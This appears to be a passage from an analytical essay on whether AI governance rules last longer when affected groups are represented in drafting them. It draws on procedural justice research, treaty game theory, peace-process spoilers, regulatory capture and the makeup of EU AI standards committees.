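Most of this research concerns people who wait for an authority to decide. *Procedural justice in negotiation* (Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler, 2008) studied people who had to reach agreement themselves. Law students played lawyers for a homeowner and a contractor in a dispute over a custom-built swimming pool. The homeowner wanted the most work for the least money, and the contractor wanted the opposite.

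In the first of two studies, students negotiated settlements for clients, and one side's gain was mostly the other's loss. Students who rated the process as fairer were more enthusiastic about recommending the settlement to their client. They also felt better during the talks and described them as more collaborative. Fairness ratings were unrelated to how much money either side got, which Hollander-Blumoff takes as evidence that polite treatment doesn't trick people into poor deals.

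In the second study, the students could create extra value, for example by finding terms that helped one side more than they hurt the other. Druckman and Wagner report that pairs with a fairer process disclosed more information and reached better joint outcomes. More of these pairs' deals were also Pareto-optimal, so no change could have helped one side without hurting the other. In her own later account, Hollander-Blumoff emphasises that these pairs divided the extra value more evenly.

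The result is encouraging for drafters who need labs to disclose what they know, but both studies were correlational. The researchers did not assign pairs to a fair or unfair process, so a pair that was getting a good deal may have rated the process more generously for that reason. Both sides also had a lawyer and either could refuse to settle, so the studies tested fair treatment among people who already had decision seats. They provide no direct evidence on what happens when negotiators add a third group or leave one out.

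The studies also measured acceptance and the quality of the deal, not whether the deal lasted for years. The students had no real client, and Hollander-Blumoff acknowledges that there was no way to track whether anyone kept to the agreement. She and Tyler instead asked the students how strongly they would recommend the deal and how likely it was to lead to a good long-term outcome. Her claim in WashU's *Fairness fares best in legal negotiations* that a feeling of fairness is likely to bring long-term adherence is a reasonable prediction, but her experiment did not test it.

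### From acceptance to compliance

People may accept a decision and still not comply with it. In Tyler and Huo's Californian study of how people responded to the police and courts, trust in the authorities' motives and fair treatment predicted acceptance (coefficients of 0.46 and 0.32) more strongly than compliance (0.12 and 0.06). Tyler and Huo suggest that fear of punishment can make people comply whether or not they accept a decision. If so, fairness would matter more for voluntary AI rules, which carry no formal penalty, than for laws with heavy fines.

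Studies that follow people for longer offer some support. In *Long-Term Success in Mediation*, Pruitt and colleagues (1993) recorded 73 community mediation sessions and interviewed the participants again four to eight months later. How well an agreement solved the immediate problems did not predict its long-term success. According to Hollander-Blumoff, perceived fairness predicted adherence better than happiness with the outcome did. *Mediation in Small Claims Court*, McEwen and Maiman's study of Maine, found that defendants who agreed to terms in mediation were almost twice as likely to meet them fully as defendants who had terms imposed by a court.

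The longest follow-up also has the strongest design. Researchers randomly assigned separating families to mediate or litigate their custody disputes, and *Child custody mediation and litigation* (2001) reports on them 12 years later. Among parents who lived apart from their children, those who had mediated had kept more contact with them than those who had litigated. Random assignment makes it likely that mediation caused the difference. But mediation gives people a veto as well as a voice, and neither this study nor the Maine one can separate the effects of the two. The results also fit the view that rules last because the parties able to break them have consented to them.

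Governments and companies also differ from parents and defendants because they act through representatives. MacCoun reports that lawyers tended to see a process as fairer than their clients did, and that professionals representing taxpayers in audits cared more about the outcome than the taxpayers did. A lab's lobbyist may leave a working group feeling respected, while the chief executive looks only at what the rule will cost. The closest research, a study of business executives' compliance with regulations, found mixed evidence that fairness had an effect.

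The link to public support is also modest. *Governing Amid Diversity* extended the theory from disputes to lawmaking, using two experiments and a survey on the legitimacy of the US Congress. Tyler argues more broadly that fair procedures make an institution legitimate and that legitimacy leads people to accept its policies. The political scientist James Gibson challenged this with a 1987 national survey. He found a link of 0.42 between fairness and legitimacy and one of 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance, but almost none (0.05) between fairness and acceptance. Tyler and a colleague replied that an indirect effect should be about that small, because 0.42 × 0.15 is about 0.06. This answers Gibson's objection, but it also means that in this survey a large improvement in perceived fairness would have gone with a barely noticeable change in acceptance.

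### Applying the argument to AI

Two weeks after the White House accord was signed, Austin (2026) argued in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that AI governance must at least be "representative, transparent, and accountable". Austin objects that a few executives and officials make the decisions in private. The morning after the signing, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, revealed an investigation into several signatories. Austin concludes that the accord reflects what the administration has chosen to permit for now, and that the administration might punish the same conduct later.

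Austin has similar doubts about the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up to coordinate testing and incident reporting. The companies say they modelled it on the American financial industry's self-regulator. But unlike that regulator, the new body has no public agency overseeing it.

Austin mainly argues that these arrangements are illegitimate. They are also fragile if, as Austin suggests, one administration can change its mind without asking anyone. The article's polls support a narrower point. In one, 86% of Americans favoured independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. That is a view about what the rules should require, and many of them might be content for experts to write the rules.

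The labs have accepted part of the argument in principle. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) acknowledges that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must determine the rules. Elections already provide a form of representation, so a company can agree with this without supporting a seat for anyone else. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* describes more direct methods, such as a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish and the Common Ground Panels in Utah. These could give unorganised members of the public a voice without needing campaign groups to speak for them.

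### The Senate's closed forums

The most specific claim that a closed process damaged AI rules concerns the US Senate. In 2023 its majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" for senators. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, had urged him that June to hold public hearings instead. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they write that technology executives got extraordinary access and that the Senate never released a comprehensive record. The resulting report emphasised funding for AI and contained little about guardrails.

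Bills on deceptive AI in elections, political advertising, high-risk AI and personal data then failed despite support from both parties. Hickok and Rotenberg say the closed forums contributed to these failures because the press and public didn't understand the proposals or the need to act. The evidence for this modest claim is weak.

Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations. A partisan breakdown could have stopped the bills no matter how open the forums were. Congress was also holding public hearings on AI at the time. Hickok testified at one in the House in March 2023, and Sam Altman of OpenAI testified at one in the Senate that May. In 2022, a major data privacy bill had also failed despite open proceedings. A House committee approved it 53 to 2, but it never reached a vote of the full House.

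Later events also count against the claim. Hickok and Rotenberg themselves report that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Schumer had by then lost control of the Senate's agenda. Yet a leading bipartisan proposal for federal AI law was still a draft that month, as Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. If public ignorance had been the main obstacle, Congress should have moved faster as concern grew. Hickok and Rotenberg can reply that many states passed bipartisan AI laws in response to their residents' concerns.

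Industry pressure might explain more than the Senate's closed forums, which cannot account for what happened in Europe. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, groups the shelved disclosure rules in Washington with a stalled bill in London and a slimmed-down AI Act in Brussels, and attributes all three to one side being organised at every stage. On this explanation, representation could still matter, since a better-organised public might have resisted the pressure, but opening the forums would not have been enough.

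The forums probably did little to help the bills and may have hurt them. Even if Hickok and Rotenberg are entirely right, their case is about whether a rule gets made, not whether it lasts, since the forums produced no law.

### What should happen if the position is right

Each mechanism leads to a prediction that the record of AI rules can contradict.

| Mechanism | What should happen | What would count against it |
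|---|---|---|
| Voice | Groups that took part and lost the argument comply anyway | They refuse or defect as often as groups that nobody consulted |
| Standing | Groups whom the organisers treated with respect stay involved when the rule comes up for revision | They leave as soon as the terms turn against them |
| Information | Widely drafted rules need fewer repairs for problems that affected groups could have foreseen | They need just as many |
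| Defence | Groups that took part resist attempts to weaken the rule, and sometimes succeed | They stay silent or make no difference |
| Attack | Lawsuits and repeal campaigns come mainly from groups that had no part | They come mainly from groups that had a seat |

Rules drafted with fairer representation should keep more of their parties and more of their content. To test this, researchers have to compare rules that demand similar things of similarly powerful parties. Druckman and Wagner likewise argue that researchers should consider fairness alongside power and the alternatives to an agreement. Governments may also consult more widely on rules that already have broad support, which would make consultation look more effective than it is.

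For rules this new, early failures are more informative than survival. If legislators delay or weaken a rule within a year or two because labs or a powerful government object, and the many groups that helped draft it cannot stop them, then representation did not protect the rule.

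## The case that rules last when those able to break them agree

Another group of scholars argues that a rule lasts if each party that could wreck it does better by keeping it than by breaking it. In their view, a fair process helps only if it changes what those parties gain or lose. An excluded union may have a good moral complaint, but if it cannot stop the rule, its exclusion will not make the rule fail sooner.

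### Agreements that enforce themselves

The idea comes largely from research on treaties, because no world government can make a state sign or obey one. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett argues that a treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing. No member should gain by leaving or cheating, and the other members must be willing to carry out the punishments they threaten. The second condition is hard to meet because punishing a state usually hurts the punishers too.

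Barrett's main example of success is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members threatened to restrict trade with states that stayed out, and the threat was believable because members feared production would otherwise move to those states. When Russia later threatened to break its obligations, the other members hinted at trade restrictions, which worked. The treaty also paid poorer countries' costs of complying, which Barrett thinks helped make the threat fair. This position therefore allows for fair terms, at least for parties whose membership matters.

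Barrett criticises the negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change for bargaining over emission limits before working out how to enforce them. People drafting AI rules could make the same mistake if they spend months deciding which tests to require and never ask what would keep a lab or a government from abandoning the rules.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, also proves that only a small number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing treaty, and that this number falls as the gains from cooperation rise. For example, suppose that cooperating costs a country 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 4. Three cooperating countries each gain 12 − 10 = 2. If one leaves, the other two would each get 8 − 10 = −2 if they continued, so they stop too, and the country that left loses its gain of 2.

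With four countries, each gains 16 − 10 = 6. If one leaves, the remaining three still gain 2 each by carrying on, so they have little reason to stop, and the country that left gets 12 without contributing. Everyone can foresee this, so the larger treaty is unstable even though its members would gain more. If each country's effort were worth 6 to every country instead of 4, even a treaty of three would be unstable.

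According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, Barrett predicts that agreements will be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow, and climate talks have repeatedly confirmed this. But the result depends on how much the members try to do together. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Van Long (2022), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, show that a large coalition can hold if its members cooperate only partially.

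Few countries host frontier AI labs, so a deep agreement on AI would need fewer members than one on climate. But if uncontrolled AI is as dangerous as some lab leaders believe, the gains from cooperation are very large, and in Barrett's model large gains make full cooperation harder to sustain.

Barrett also warns against applying the theory carelessly to companies, because courts can enforce contracts between firms. Courts can enforce national laws too. A lab that dislikes a law can lobby against it, but cannot withdraw from it as a state can withdraw from a treaty. Consent should therefore matter most for treaties and voluntary pledges, and less for laws with real penalties.

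### Rules that look well kept

States keep most of the treaties they sign, possibly because they choose treaties they can keep without much effort. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes this point against some scholars who have concluded from the high compliance that punishment hardly matters. It compares them to a school board member who finds that the orchestras in her district make no more mistakes than those in a neighbouring district, although hers have lost 75% of their rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

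Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, or how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them. To sustain a cut of 5%, each must threaten to abandon the deal for two periods if the other cheats. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so they need longer punishments. On the size of the punishment, Downs and colleagues write that "fairness and justice must take a back seat to the correct disincentive." Even threatening to end cooperation for good cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19%.

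The history of trade fits this model. When states agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made the rules easier to enforce. Either party to a dispute could previously block a ruling, but under the World Trade Organization (WTO), a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it. Arms control fits less well, because the treaties at the end of the Cold War required large cuts without strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway. They may be right, but the example shows that depth is hard to measure, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. They also cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol mostly formalized cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, which would weaken Barrett's best example.

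Labs may agree only to steps they already planned to take. A rule requiring those steps could last as easily as a vague pledge, but its survival wouldn't show that labs' consent can sustain a rule that requires them to give something up.

### When a lab does better by staying

A simple repeated game shows what consent has to achieve. Two labs are bound by a rule, such as a limit on how fast they may scale up their models. In each round, each lab either keeps the rule or breaks it. If one breaks it, the other stops cooperating for good, which game theorists call the grim strategy. Four symbols describe a lab's position:

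- T is the temptation, or what a lab gets in the round when it breaks the rule while its rival keeps it.
- R is the reward, or what it gets in each round when both keep the rule.
- P is what it gets in each round after cooperation has ended.
- d is the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one, between 0 and 1.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. A lab that always keeps the rule gets R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−d). A lab that breaks the rule gets T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + dP/(1−d). Keeping the rule is at least as good if

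R/(1−d) ≥ T + dP/(1−d).

Multiplying both sides by 1−d gives R ≥ T − d(T−P), and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The fraction on the right is the minimum weight a lab must give future payoffs for the rule to hold. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Situation | T | R | P | Smallest d that keeps the lab in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A fair process makes cooperation worth more | 5 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
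| The prize for breaking away grows | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Larger prize and a fair process | 9 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Larger prize and a heavier penalty | 9 | 3 | −3 | 0.5 |

Fairness helps in both cases, but half as much when the prize is larger. With T at 9, the reward for cooperation would have to rise from 3 to 5 to bring the threshold back to 0.5, and it seems unlikely that a better-run working group could be worth that much to a lab. A penalty that lowers P from 1 to −3 would also bring the threshold back to 0.5. The core of the position is that a fair process can tip a close decision but probably can't stop a lab from breaking away if it expects a huge advantage from doing so.

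The example assumes that each lab notices cheating at once, although much of the evidence would sit inside the other lab. It leaves out governments, courts and any third lab. It also keeps the payoffs fixed, although a breakthrough could give one lab such a lead that its rival's refusal to cooperate no longer hurts it. Barrett points out that parties can renegotiate. After a breach, both labs might prefer to forgive and start again, so the threat to stop cooperating for good may not be believable.

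### Spoilers

A spoiler is a party that can wreck an agreement and gains from doing so. The term comes from research on civil wars. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman, 2000) applies it only to leaders and groups who use violence against a peace process. Some spoilers sign the agreement and then fail to carry it out, while others attack it from outside.

Stedman argues that the right response depends on what a spoiler wants. A limited spoiler has a specific demand, such as security for its followers, which the other parties may be able to meet. A greedy spoiler raises its demands when it risks little by doing so, so concessions to it need firm limits. A total spoiler wants all the power and will treat any deal as a tactic. Stedman recommends answering a total spoiler with either force or a "departing train", in which the process goes ahead on a fixed date whether or not the spoiler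 has joined. The United Nations used the departing train in Cambodia, where elections went ahead without the Khmer Rouge. A government does something similar when it sets a date for a law to apply and won't wait for every lab to agree.

Rwanda shows how much harm an outside spoiler can do. The 1993 Arusha Accords were meant to end the country's civil war through power-sharing. The rebel Rwandan Patriotic Front vetoed a role in government for the CDR, a party of Hutu extremists, although the United States and France wanted to include it. The extremists rejected the accords and in 1994 launched a genocide that killed more than 800,000 people in less than three months.

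Giving the CDR a seat might not have helped. Stedman classes it as a total spoiler, which no concession would have satisfied, and blames the lack of any plan to contain it. The UN sent a weaker peacekeeping force than the parties had agreed on. The case supports the claim that negotiators must deal with anyone able to wreck an agreement, but inviting them to the talks is only one way to do that.

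Supporters of fair representation can use the same argument. Groups left out of AI talks can wreck a rule peacefully by challenging it in court, helping to vote out the politicians behind it, or publicising a private deal until its signatories regret it. GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers* summarises research arguing that an imposed or badly designed peace process can itself encourage spoiling.

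The natural answer is to invite those groups too, since they proved able to break the rule. But if people identify the parties that matter only after a rule fails, the position can explain any outcome. A fair test requires naming those parties beforehand. It would then count against the position if a rule collapsed although all of them were doing well under it, or if a demanding voluntary rule survived although one of them was better off leaving.

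### Whose presence helps

Mediators also care about how their choice of participants reflects on them. Lanz (2011), in *Who Gets a Seat at the Table?*, separates two questions that people often conflate: whether including a party makes a lasting settlement more likely, and whether including it fits the values of the mediators and sponsors. The answers can differ, which gives four situations. The AI parallels in the last column are hypothetical.

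| Does presence help? | Do the sponsors' values favour it? | Lanz's example | Possible parallel in AI talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nepal in 2006, where seven political parties joined deadlocked talks and helped to end the war | An evaluator whom labs and governments both trust |
| No | Yes | Arusha, where parties without armed force gained a large share of the planned government | Dozens of campaign groups in talks about one technical test |
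| Yes | No | Hamas, which controlled territory but which the United States and EU considered a terrorist group | A Chinese lab in a coalition of democracies |
| No | No | The Dayton talks on Bosnia, which left out Bosnian Serb leaders indicted for war crimes | A company that often breaks AI laws and joins only to delay the text |

Lanz thinks mediators should usually put the practical question first and exclude a useful party on moral grounds only in extreme cases. When the practical and moral answers conflict, mediators can talk in secret to a party they cannot invite openly. They can also consult groups whose presence would make the talks unmanageable, which gives those groups some influence without a seat.

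Both remedies have drawbacks. Secret talks produced the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, but Lanz cites the argument that leaving out civil society prevented a broad peace movement from forming, which later hurt the accords. Lanz also acknowledges that the framework does not rest on systematic evidence. It helps sort cases but can't show how often wider participation helps.

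### The case for small, private talks

If some parties make a settlement harder, a small, private negotiation may be better. A small group can meet at short notice and has fewer members who can block a deal. Privacy lets negotiators suggest concessions without their own side accusing them of weakness. An AI lab may also be willing to describe a dangerous flaw in its model to five people but not to a public meeting.

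Publicity can also change how people bargain. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* models negotiators who work for someone else and want to look skilled. When their employers can watch the talks, less skilled ones bargain more aggressively to hide their weakness, which makes delay and failure more likely.

Trade disputes provide evidence from real negotiations. WTO members must consult each other privately before they can take a dispute to a panel, but other members can sometimes join as third parties. Busch and Reinhardt (2006), in *Three's a Crowd*, examined disputes up to 2002 and found that third parties made early settlement less likely. Kucik and Pelc (2015) report in *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* that the odds fell by more than half on average. Busch and Reinhardt's explanation is that governments act tough in front of an audience.

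Kucik and Pelc accept this finding but show that private settlements put countries outside the dispute at a disadvantage. They studied 242 disputes and the trade that followed over the next five years. After an early private settlement, their model predicts that a complainant sells about $750,000 of the disputed goods a year to the other side, compared with $484,000 for other WTO members. They found no significant advantage for complainants after a public ruling. The presence of third parties also made the gains more even. So although third parties made settlement harder, they also protected countries that were absent.

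These studies measure whether governments reach a deal and who gains from it, but not how long the deal lasts. Secrecy may also reduce public support. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (2023), a survey experiment with American adults, found that people generally disliked secrecy.

Kucik and Pelc suggest a sensible compromise. They think the main problem is keeping the result secret, not the talks. By that standard, executives negotiating an AI accord over a private lunch do less harm than a government that never publishes its rulebook.

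### Who makes this case about AI

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) makes a moderate version of the argument. It suggests splitting the international AI summits into two tracks. A core track on governing the most advanced AI would be limited to countries chosen by criteria such as AI capabilities, talent and legal authority over leading developers. A second track, open to many more countries, would discuss how AI can serve the public. The core countries would choose the hosts and set the core agenda. The memo dates from before the Paris summit of 2025 and appeared on a preprint server in January 2026.

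Leading labs would join the core track, but as observers if only countries can be members. Observer status fits an approach based on who can break the rules if each government can bind its own labs by law, even though the labs would have to follow them. If a government can't or won't do that, its signature does little to stop its labs from breaking the rules, and the labs' own agreement matters more.

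The three lab heads who called for a US-led coalition in June 2026 proposed a narrower group. They did so at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, France. According to a source cited by CNBC, Amodei wanted the members to cooperate on access to frontier models and trade in chips, and to exclude China. In his published remarks, Altman called more broadly for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing", PYMNTS reports.

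Access to models and chips could give members a reason to stay, much as trade did in the Montreal Protocol. But the Montreal sanctions also gave outsiders a reason to join. China could not escape restrictions on models and chips by joining a coalition designed to exclude it, so it would have strong reason to build its own chips and ignore the coalition's rules. Members may also hesitate to rely on a coalition whose leader can withdraw its main benefit overnight. Days before the lunch, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most powerful new models, which increased European and Canadian fears of an American "kill switch".

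The Indian Express opinion column *AI global governance needs China to sign on* starts from the same concern with power but draws the opposite conclusion about China. It argues that no regime can succeed without China, the only country besides the United States with real frontier capability. Developers across Asia, Africa and Latin America already build on Chinese models with downloadable weights, which rules for Western labs cannot govern. The column predicts that China, if excluded, will form a rival bloc with its own standards.

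The column's evidence comes from UN talks on cyber operations. An expert group that first met in 2004 took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms for states, and the next round ended in deadlock. The column concludes that such norms are possible only when the main adversaries take part, but that AI moves too fast for a decade-long process.

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States and China made a small start by agreeing on a way to communicate about AI incidents, with a dialogue due in November 2026. Each side benefits from hearing about a dangerous accident early and gives up little in return, so the channel could last without enforcement. Both would give up much more under a rule that slowed their labs. Twenty other countries and the EU have gone further and signed a call to keep AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body, but neither the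 United States nor China signed it.

In November 2024, the lawyers Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess complained in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that labs had too little influence over the EU code. They calculated that labs made up only about 4% of some 1,000 participants. They also pointed out that the AI Act lets the AI Office invite labs to help draw up the code, while other groups may only support the process. They warned that very few labs might rely on the code if it ignored what labs know about how the technology works.

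The warning is more persuasive than the percentage, because labs could refuse to sign no matter how few of them took part in the drafting. They needed a text they could accept, and a larger share of the seats was only one way to get it.

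## The case that a seat without power protects the strongest

Some critics agree that rules last when the strongest parties accept them, but see this as the problem. If organisers invite everyone but leave each party's leverage unchanged, the rule will be close to what the strongest party wanted, and the other participants will have endorsed it. A lab may prefer this to writing the rule alone, because a union that helped draft the rule would look inconsistent if it later attacked it.

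Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), about American programmes for poor city neighbourhoods, argued that participation without a shift in power lets officials claim they considered every side, although only some sides benefit. Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation for the federal housing department, ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power they give citizens. The last column of the table below applies her ranking to rule-making.

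| Rung | Arnstein's category | What participants can do | Rough equivalent in rule-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation, 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Listen while officials "educate" or "cure" them | An advisory board that exists for publicity |
| 3. Informing, 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Hear the plans and comment on them | An observer seat or a comment round |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Advise, while others keep the right to decide | A drafting seat on a text that others approve |
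| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Bargain with those in power | A decision seat with a veto |
| 7. Delegated power, 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Hold most of the decision seats, or run the programme | A body in which affected groups have most of the votes |

Arnstein describes a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, about six small playgrounds. The neighbourhood was half black and half white, but the city planned four playgrounds for the white district and two for the black one. When black representatives pointed this out, an official gave a long technical explanation about land and costs. Most residents didn't understand it, and they endorsed the plan anyway.

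The official's jargon intimidated those residents, but a more polished process might have left them satisfied with the same plan. Lind and Tyler, whose research supports the case for fair representation, use the term "false" procedural justice for a process that feels fair but yields unfair terms. Lind's experiment with comments that came too late to matter suggests this could happen easily. The swimming-pool negotiations are more reassuring, but both sides there could refuse the deal.

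Consultation can change a plan. In Denver, planners wanted to offer residents consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave them credit, so the planners switched to setting up credit institutions. The planners gave up little by switching. A lab would give up a great deal by delaying a model, so Denver is weak evidence that a lab would listen to a comment asking it to do so.

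People can also recognise sham participation. In New Haven, officials told 300 residents that their meeting was an example of participation in planning, then asked for a show of hands on whether they wanted services such as a health clinic. This and earlier meetings made residents suspicious enough to demand control of the programme. A sham process may therefore protect a rule only until participants realise how little influence they had.

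Negotiators have similar worries about peace talks. The committee set up to write a constitution for Syria gave 50 seats each to the government, the opposition and civil society. In *Strategies of inclusion in peacemaking*, Landau and Hirblinger ask whether the civil society delegates would influence the text or just provide a photo opportunity. They also warn that groups may compete for seats. If an AI drafting body reserved two places for civil society, unions and authors might spend their energy competing for them while the labs drafted the rules.

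Labs could reply that they consult outsiders themselves. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents with a survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with ten. The documents recommended participation partly to give affected communities more power, but the practitioners' companies mostly involved people for commercial reasons, such as pleasing customers or complying with the law. Most survey respondents came from a paid survey platform, so the results may not describe the few companies that build frontier models.

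### How capture happens

Capture means that a rule-making process comes to serve the firms it is supposed to regulate, which can happen without bribery. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described companies influencing the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics and nine mentioned companies' management of information. These counts show which channels experts worried about, but they don't measure how much any channel changed a rule. Since then, membership counts, complaints and official inquiries have made it possible to follow some of these channels in detail, particularly in Europe.

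Companies can influence rules most easily before drafting starts, when they can have a subject removed instead of arguing about it for months. People who join later can only discuss what is left. Siemens was among the main supporters of excluding products covered by EU machinery rules from the AI Act, according to UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy*.

Participants who bring a draft text also have an advantage. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, drew on interviews with more than ten people involved in writing European AI standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties explained that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company can submit its internal policy, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the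 less the company has to change.

Officials also need technical information, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, who in AI often work for the dominant companies. The information these experts give may be accurate but still selective. An official who has heard only from labs about what a safety test costs can't easily tell whether a cheaper test exists.

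Who can keep up then depends on staff time. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called collecting feedback and attending the meetings a full-time job. One expert from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents. An officer on a national AI committee said such committees can have more than a hundred members, but about twenty follow the work and at most five write the standards.

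Private meetings give companies another chance to make their case. Corporate Europe Observatory and SOMO, a Dutch research group, examined records of lobbying on the EU's data centre policy. Business interests took part in almost 94% of the contacts, according to EEB's *No evidence of a scandal* (2026). That figure measures access, and officials may have good reasons to meet the companies that build data centres. The labs' separate workshops with the chairs of the EU code raise the same concern about private access.

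People can also move between companies and public bodies, or work for both at once. The European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs Siemens' supervisory board, as its unpaid special envoy for industrial AI until March 2027. Campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, and she opened an inquiry into how the Commission handled possible conflicts of interest. The Commission says in its defence that anyone will be able to scrutinise Snabe's report. But it refused to give members of the European Parliament several documents about the appointment.

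### Forty voluntary schemes

The broadest evidence that seats do not bring protection comes from outside AI. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) assessed forty initiatives that set human rights standards for companies. Each had a governing body with several stakeholder groups, standards that affected human rights in more than one country, and some way to check compliance, such as monitoring or a complaints procedure. The researchers looked at the scope of the standards, the checks, the remedies for victims and the evidence of impact.

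After a decade of work, MSI Integrity concluded that the "grand experiment" of multi-stakeholder initiatives "has failed". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs* quotes its finding that these initiatives are ineffective at holding companies accountable, protecting people's rights and giving victims a remedy. MSI Integrity still considers them useful for learning, dialogue and building trust. The Centre reports that MSI Integrity's press release called for more effective regulation of corporations.

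These initiatives gave stakeholders a role in governance, which is more than most participants in AI rule-making get, so the result is discouraging for anyone who thinks a better seat would be enough. But a review of existing schemes can't show whether workers would have been worse off without them. It also can't easily separate the effect of unequal power from that of voluntary membership, since a company that dislikes a strict scheme can leave. A contributor to the debate on the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs* page argued that it was too soon to give up on such initiatives. MSI Integrity's findings support the claim that unequal participation produces weak protection, but they don't show that weak rules last, because the study did not set out to measure durability.

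### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The AI Act leaves many technical details to "harmonised standards". A company that follows one can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. The committee's current work covers high-risk uses of AI, for example in education or at work, and not frontier models as such. This work still matters for labs because European standards are due to replace the EU code.

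CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites for people involved in it. Of the 143 it found, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The sample is incomplete, since the Commission put the full membership at more than 200, and people who advertise their committee work online may differ from those who don't.

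Head counts also don't show how votes are cast. National standards bodies vote on the drafts, and a multinational can join the body in every country where it has a branch. One expert recalled a meeting where people from seven countries voiced similar views and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although they had to present the position their national body had agreed. Two of the 89 members of the British committee were from civil society. Four EU-funded organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers can join the discussions but have no vote.

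In January 2025 the Commission accepted that industry was in the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards (European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025)). But a year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, citing an internal questionnaire launched in March 2025. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that only committee members and some officials can use.

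The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. If the questionnaire recorded consultants as independents, that alone could explain the difference, because the corporate share in Corporate Europe Observatory's count falls from 55% to 38% without its 24 consultants. So it matters whom the consultants work for, and they don't have to declare it publicly. People close to industry have also complained about the balance. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reports unequal participation and influence in standards committees, with particular concern for startups. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association.

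In their own reply to the Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC explained that their rules keep working documents inside the organisations, but that anyone can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry. They added that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, including through a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. They gave no breakdown of the membership.

On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. She accepted that the Commission properly reviews the standards before approving them and is working to increase civil society's participation, and she encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The decision weakens the charge that nobody supervises the process, but outsiders still cannot see who argued for what.

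The best test of capture is whether the companies got the text they wanted, and in one important dispute they didn't. Large American technology companies pushed for the committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that a Microsoft employee had edited, as its standard on quality management. The Commission ruled it unsuitable, objecting that it deals with risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act deals with risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the Commission approved a separate European standard on quality management, the first harmonised standard under the AI Act.

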